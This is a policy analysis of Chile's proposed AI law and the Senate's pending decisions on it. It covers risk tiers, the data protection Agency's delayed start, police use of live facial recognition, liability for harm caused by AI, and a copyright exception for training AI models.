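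A country can also regulate AI strictly without a general law. China has binding rules for particular applications, including a requirement since September 2025 to label AI-generated content. Chile's separate bill on realistic imitations of people is similarly narrow. According to Cooperativa, it recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators. Congress could continue to address one problem at a time, but people would have no specific protection from a harmful use until legislators passed a law on it.

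### Can a law assign risk in advance?

The bill classifies uses of AI, not models. Amunátegui and colleagues argue that risk can no longer be classified by function, because one general-purpose model can do many things. However, their own example supports the bill's approach. Their customer service chatbot and their surgical tool might run on the same model, but the bill would probably treat the chatbot as limited-risk and the surgical tool as high-risk.

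Under the Chamber's broad definition of a "use", a hospital that adapted an ordinary chatbot to decide which patients to see first could be responsible for a high-risk use, even if the chatbot's developer never intended that use.

Chile has a general electricity law, which also weakens the comparison with electricity. That law governs the companies that generate, transmit and distribute power, while other laws cover most uses of it. A general AI law could similarly cover the companies that supply models and leave uses to sectoral laws, which is close to the Universidad Católica's plan. The Boric bill instead regulates uses and has no separate rules for general-purpose models.

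The objection is stronger when a company offers an AI assistant that the public can use for any purpose. The same person might ask it for a recipe, an explanation of a blood test and advice about being dismissed from a job. If the riskiest possible use determined the tier, almost every assistant would be high-risk. If the most common use determined it, the stricter duties would not apply to the medical advice. The EU did not anticipate generative AI in its first draft in 2021 either, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Chile would probably need a similar chapter.

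Uses that nobody has thought of yet are also difficult to classify. With an official list, as in the 2024 text, companies can check how their uses are classified, but a dangerous new use isn't listed until the next update. The Chamber's text has no list, so it would cover new uses sooner but give companies less certainty. Providing that certainty was one of Etcheverry's main arguments for the bill.

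Classification by use should work reasonably well for products with a stated purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applications. Automated decisions are also most likely to affect someone's rights in these cases. This approach works much less well for open-ended assistants.

### Would the law deter investment or adoption?

There is no direct evidence from Chile, because the bill has never been in force. A good forecast would need at least an estimate of how many systems would be high-risk and what it would cost to make them comply.

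Amunátegui and colleagues say the bill creates uncertainty that discourages local investment, but their evidence is European. They cite the concern in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness that unclear rules and higher costs could exclude European companies from early AI innovations. Yet they also say one of the bill's merits is that having rules could attract technology investment to Chile. Both effects are possible, because clear rules might reassure a large foreign company while compliance costs discourage a small local one.

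Companies have made more specific objections, though these concern the 2024 text. Amazon told the Chamber's committee that the unacceptable and high-risk categories were too broad and that the bill might conflict with existing law. The Latin American Internet Association (ALAI), an industry group, predicted that the bill, particularly its risk categories, would create an excessive administrative burden and legal uncertainty. Both have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the Consejo para la Transparencia, a public body, also warned of contradictions with existing law and of regulating too much or too early.

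The law might lead some companies to hide their use of AI instead of giving it up. In a 2024 consultation that Amunátegui and colleagues cite, experts worried that companies would not declare their AI systems because they could not afford the required measures. The public would then bear the risks of those systems without the law's protection.

The experience of the United States and Singapore does not settle the question either. Both had abundant capital and strong technology industries before the current debate about AI rules, so their success cannot be attributed to light regulation. The tax benefit that Lincolao wanted for technology firms would affect investment more directly than removing the risk tiers would.

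The EU's experience is better evidence of how hard such a law is to apply. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also proposed extending some of the simpler requirements for small firms, including those on documentation, to slightly larger ones.

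While the EU was still discussing a delay, Amunátegui and colleagues argued that a long one would be practically useless and would show that the law was badly designed. But the EU has kept its risk categories, and its original bans have applied since February 2025. The delay suggests more strongly that the EU underestimated the preparation needed than that classifying AI by risk is a mistake. It is still a warning for Chile, because the bill's 2024 text allowed only 12 months for writing the detailed rules.

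The EU also had well-established data protection and cybersecurity rules when it regulated AI, while Chile passed its main laws on both only in 2024. Álvarez and Mena recommended putting those laws into practice before regulating AI, and choosing a simpler system that Chile could realistically supervise. This is a good argument for introducing the duties gradually, whether or not the law has tiers.

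The sectoral approach could also create uncertainty for companies. Amunátegui and colleagues note that this has happened in the EU, where national authorities have interpreted the data protection rules differently. If Chile left AI to its consumer, health and financial regulators, a company selling one product to banks and hospitals might face two interpretations of what counts as adequate testing.

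Leaving the question open also has drawbacks. Amunátegui and colleagues warn that bills that never reach consensus create legal uncertainty, leave people unprotected and hold back AI development. Chilean companies have spent more than two years preparing for a law whose basic design may still change.

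## Disputes over enforcement, facial recognition, liability and copyright

Besides deciding on risk tiers, the Senate will have to settle who enforces the law, when the police can scan faces in public, what people harmed by AI must prove in court, and whether developers can train models on copyrighted works without permission. The 2024 text had a clause on each of these issues.

### An enforcer that is not yet running

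The government chose the Agency because AI systems depend on data. That reasoning fits a hiring tool or a credit score, where the same conduct could violate both the data protection law and the AI law. It fits less well for a system that controls a crane, which could kill someone without processing any personal data.

A transitional article of the bill, in Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), charges the first year's extra spending to the science ministry's budget and lets the finance ministry top it up from the Treasury. The article gives no amount, though cost estimates normally appear in a separate report from the budget office. It reserves nothing for the Agency, which comes under the economy ministry. The science ministry would also need money for the new department of technology and AI that the government planned to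 create inside it. The Agency could therefore have too few staff to use its new powers.

A more basic problem is that the Agency is not yet operating. Law 21.719, which created it, appeared in the official gazette on 13 December 2024 (Diario Oficial, *Ley núm. 21.719*, 2024) and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. On 1 September 2026 the Kast government asked Congress to postpone that date by a year. It wanted time to phase in the rules and set up the Agency, according to *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Carey. The postponement bill is Boletín 18.623-07 (Flisfisch and Vilches, *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026).

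Marcelo Drago, president of an association of data protection professionals, blamed the state's lack of preparation. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), he said the Agency should have been in place since May and the solution was to send and approve a new slate of candidates quickly. He wanted a delay of at most six months, arguing that a longer one rewarded organisations that had not prepared.

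The bill's supporters argued that companies and public bodies needed more time to adapt and that the Agency needed time to write its rules. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the Senate's constitution committee unanimously approved the bill in general in October. The committee also heard a proposal from former senator Felipe Harboe to phase the law in and keep its substantive rules in force.

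The full Senate shortened the delay slightly, to 15 October 2027. El Tipógrafo's *Postergan hasta 2027 vigencia de Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports the Senate's approval on 31 October, and CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026) gives the vote as 33 to 6. The senators also enlarged the Agency's governing council from three members to five, as the government had proposed. Members would serve a single six-year term, with shorter terms for some of the first appointees so that part of the council changes every two years. The President proposes candidates, and two-thirds of serving senators must approve them. This requirement makes it hard for one party to control the Agency, but a minority of senators could also block candidates and leave seats empty.

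Congress approved the postponement of the data protection law about two weeks before the original deadline. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported the approval on 18 November and attributed the postponement partly to the Agency not yet being in place. A day later, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that the postponement bill was ready to become law and provided for the early appointment of the council. The bill must be published in the official gazette to take effect, and its publication is unconfirmed.

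*Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), an opinion column in El Mostrador, argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if Chile uses them to appoint the council, set up the Agency and publish its guidance on time. The AI bill depends on the same preparations. Under the 2024 text, an AI law published during 2027 would take effect in January 2028, less than three months after the Agency starts enforcing the data law.

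The delay matters even if Chile never passes an AI law, because it would also postpone until October 2027 the right in Law 21.719 to object to significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, such as an automatic loan refusal. If the Senate adopts the Kast government's amendment, which leaves penalties to other laws, the data law could become the Agency's main means of dealing with AI.

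### Challenging the Agency in court

Article 27 lets anyone harmed by the Agency's final decision, or by a decision that halts a case, challenge it in a court of appeals within 15 working days. This could help victims whose complaints the Agency dropped as well as companies it fined. The court could suspend the decision if enforcing it might cause irreparable harm.

The Supreme Court found most of this consistent with the procedure it recommends for all challenges to administrative decisions. According to its June 2024 report, published by the Poder Judicial, Chile has about 100 such procedures, each with its own rules. The court would prefer special administrative tribunals and wants a more uniform system until they exist.

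The Supreme Court's main disagreements with the bill were over where a case should start and how it could continue. The bill sends a claim to the appeals court where the claimant is domiciled. The Court would let the claimant choose among the place where the Agency made the decision, the place where the decision took effect and the location of any property involved. This difference could matter for companies based only abroad, which have no home court in Chile.

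The bill allows a further challenge in the Supreme Court but does not specify its type. The court recommended ruling out an ordinary appeal and allowing only cassation, which reviews errors of law and procedure. It also recommended letting claimants correct a defective filing before a court rejects it. Whether the Chamber made any of these changes is unconfirmed.

### The police exception for facial recognition

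Article 6(e) bans live biometric identification in publicly accessible places. The ban covers systems that compare people's faces or other biometric data with a database when the user does not know in advance whether a particular person is in it. Publicly accessible places include private property, so a shopping centre could not scan its visitors for known shoplifters. The ban does not cover unlocking a phone with a face or searching recorded video the next day.

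The exception for police and prosecutors covers *crímenes* and *simples delitos*, the two more serious of Chile's three classes of offence, so police could scan a crowd for someone wanted for stealing a bicycle as well as for a murder suspect. They could also do so to guard against "threats to public security", a phrase that the bill does not define and that police might apply to a demonstration.

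In its message to Congress, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia warned that some biometric identification systems lend themselves to mass surveillance and could undermine fundamental rights. Live facial recognition checks everyone who passes the camera, including people nobody suspects of anything. Some people might stay away from a protest or a religious service if they thought the police would have a record of their attendance.

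Even a fairly accurate facial recognition system can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a metro station and ten of them are on a police list. A system that recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Police could reduce the false alerts by requiring a closer match, but the system would then miss more wanted people. An officer could also check each alert before stopping anyone, though the bill does not specifically require this.

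The security argument for a live system is that it could find a fugitive in a crowd that officers could not search by eye, while recorded video might show only where the person had been. Limiting the technology to the most serious offences would also prevent its use against crimes such as repeated theft, which affect many more people. But the message describes the exception without explaining why it should cover ordinary crimes.

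Urgency does not justify leaving out judicial approval either, since the EU Act lets police start in an urgent case and request authorisation within 24 hours. The Act limits live identification to finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. The Chilean exception is narrower in one respect, because it does not clearly cover a search for a missing person when nobody suspects a crime.

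The 2024 text also limits the police in other ways. Its ban on face databases built by untargeted scraping has no police exception, so officers could not compare a crowd with a database scraped that way from social media. The exception that does allow police facial recognition requires officers to act "in accordance with the law", which leaves room for another law to require a warrant. If the science ministry listed police facial recognition as high-risk, the duties on logging and human supervision would also apply.

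According to CNN Chile's November summary of the bill, the Chamber kept the ban and some exceptions, but their exact wording is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether the Kast government's replacement text contains a ban. Without one, shopping centres and other private users would still have to follow data protection law.

### What a victim would have to prove

The Agency's fines would not compensate people harmed by the use of an AI system, who would need to sue the operator under Article 28. They could request compensation, an end to the harmful activity, measures to stop the infringement from continuing, and publication of the judgment in a newspaper at the loser's expense. Under Article 29, these claims would follow Chile's summary procedure. The Supreme Court supported this because it is faster, but found the wording on newspaper publication unclear.

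Article 28 does not mention fault, but the government described the claim in its message as one for liability *por culpa* (based on fault), and the Supreme Court thought the article seemed to assume the usual conditions for civil liability. A claimant would therefore probably have to prove that the operator was careless and that this carelessness caused the claimant harm.

If a hospital's AI system wrongly ranked a patient as non-urgent and the patient's condition got worse while waiting, medical records could show the harm. To prove carelessness, the patient might need evidence that the hospital had ignored earlier errors or that the developer had tested the system badly. The patient would also have to show that proper care would have led to earlier treatment and a better result. The hospital and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

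The duties on high-risk systems could make fault easier to prove, because Chilean courts often treat the breach of a legal safety duty as fault in itself. If the developer had skipped a required risk assessment, the patient might not have to show what a careful developer would have done, but would still have to prove causation. If the Senate removed those duties, claimants would lose this advantage unless another law imposed similar ones.

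It is also unclear who would pay, because article 28 does not divide responsibility among operators, such as the developer and the hospital. Amunátegui and colleagues report a related criticism that the European approach leaves urgent questions about liability and copyright unresolved.

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. The main argument for strict liability is that victims cannot easily investigate a complex system, while companies can test it, insure against its failures and include the cost in its price. Companies would also have a reason to do more to prevent harm than the minimum a court would consider careful.

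The argument against liability for every error is that even a good system makes mistakes. A hospital that had to pay for all of them might abandon a tool that made fewer errors than its doctors, and small developers might struggle to buy insurance. A developer might also have to pay for harm caused by a use it had warned against.

Legislators could instead keep the fault rule but change who has to prove what. A court could, for instance, presume that an operator was careless if the operator had not kept the required logs. This would deal with the lack of evidence without making careful companies pay for every accident. By contrast, the safe harbour that Amunátegui and colleagues propose would help companies by presuming that they had taken due care.

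The EU has not settled on one approach to AI liability. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases. But the EU's 2024 product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The 2024 text may already contain a stricter rule for sandboxes. Article 21 makes participating companies liable for "any harm" that their experiments cause to third parties, and does not mention fault. Read literally, it could treat a company testing a system under official supervision more harshly than one already selling it. But the government's message links the clause to a standard of diligence, which suggests that fault might still matter. Research and open-source components, which are largely exempt from the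 bill's other duties, remain subject to civil liability.

It is unconfirmed whether articles 28 and 29 remained in the bill after the Chamber's cuts. The Chamber kept provisions on confidentiality, infringements and penalties, which were in the same title of the 2024 text as the civil claim. If the deputies removed the civil claim, victims could still sue under the Civil Code.

### Training AI on copyrighted works

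Developers train language and image models by copying large numbers of works and extracting statistical patterns from them. Copying a protected work can infringe copyright unless the owner agrees or the law makes an exception. Article 31 of the 2024 text would have created such an exception by adding article 71 T to Chile's copyright law, Law 17.336.

The clause would let anyone reproduce, adapt, distribute or communicate a lawfully published work to the public without permission or payment. They could do so only to extract, compare or classify data, or perform other statistical analysis on it, and the use could not be a "disguised exploitation" of protected works. The government said this would bring the law up to date with the large-scale data analysis involved in training AI.

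The wording leaves a lot for courts to decide. A developer could argue that training is only statistical analysis, while a newspaper could reply that training a chatbot to answer readers' questions from its articles is the disguised exploitation that the clause rules out. In the law thesis *Proyecto de ley que regula la inteligencia artificial en Chile*, Magliona Markovicth (2024) criticised the bill for being unclear about both generative AI and intellectual property.

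The exception is also broader than the EU's general exception for text and data mining. EU law lets rights holders opt out of commercial mining, and requires the person copying a work to have lawful access to it. The Chilean clause has no opt-out and requires only that the work was lawfully published, so, read literally, it would let a developer use a pirated copy of a published novel.

The Chamber probably removed the exception. It was in a title amending other laws, and Amunátegui and colleagues list no such amendments among the contents of the version that reached the Senate. The Chamber also added copyright infringement to its definition of an AI incident, which suggests that the deputies were more concerned with protecting authors.

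The Kast government then tried to pass almost the same clause in another bill. *Provision in Kast's sweeping reform bill*, an alert from the Dutch development organisation Hivos, reports that it was in the economic bill that the President sent to Congress on 22 April 2026. The new clause had the same article number and much of the same wording. The government rejected the Boric bill's general approach but adopted this clause, one of that bill's most permissive provisions.

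Organisations representing writers, journalists, authors and artists objected to the use of works without payment or authorisation. Their members could lose licensing income and have to compete with products trained on their work. The science and finance ministries replied that Chilean law needed to catch up with the development of AI.

Another argument for the exception is that Chilean copyright law has little control over copying abroad. A ban on unlicensed training would therefore mainly restrict developers in Chile, while Chileans could still use foreign models trained under more permissive rules. This is a good reason to help local developers, but not necessarily to deny authors payment. Congress could include an opt-out, or a collective licence under which developers would pay a body that distributes the money to rights holders.

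On 20 May 2026, the deputies voted 104 against and 43 in favour, with 7 abstentions, but it is not entirely clear whether they rejected the copyright clause or the whole bill. The title of the Hivos alert refers to the clause, but according to its text the deputies rejected the bill, as the Finance committee had already done. A separate vote on the clause seems more likely. Parties allied with Kast hold close to half of the Chamber's 155 seats, so defeating the whole bill by that margin would have required many of their deputies to oppose or abandon the President's main economic bill.

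On either reading, the deputies did not approve the exception. Whether the government included it again in its 4 December amendment is unconfirmed. Unless Congress passes a similar clause, developers who copy protected works in Chile will need permission or an existing exception in Law 17.336.
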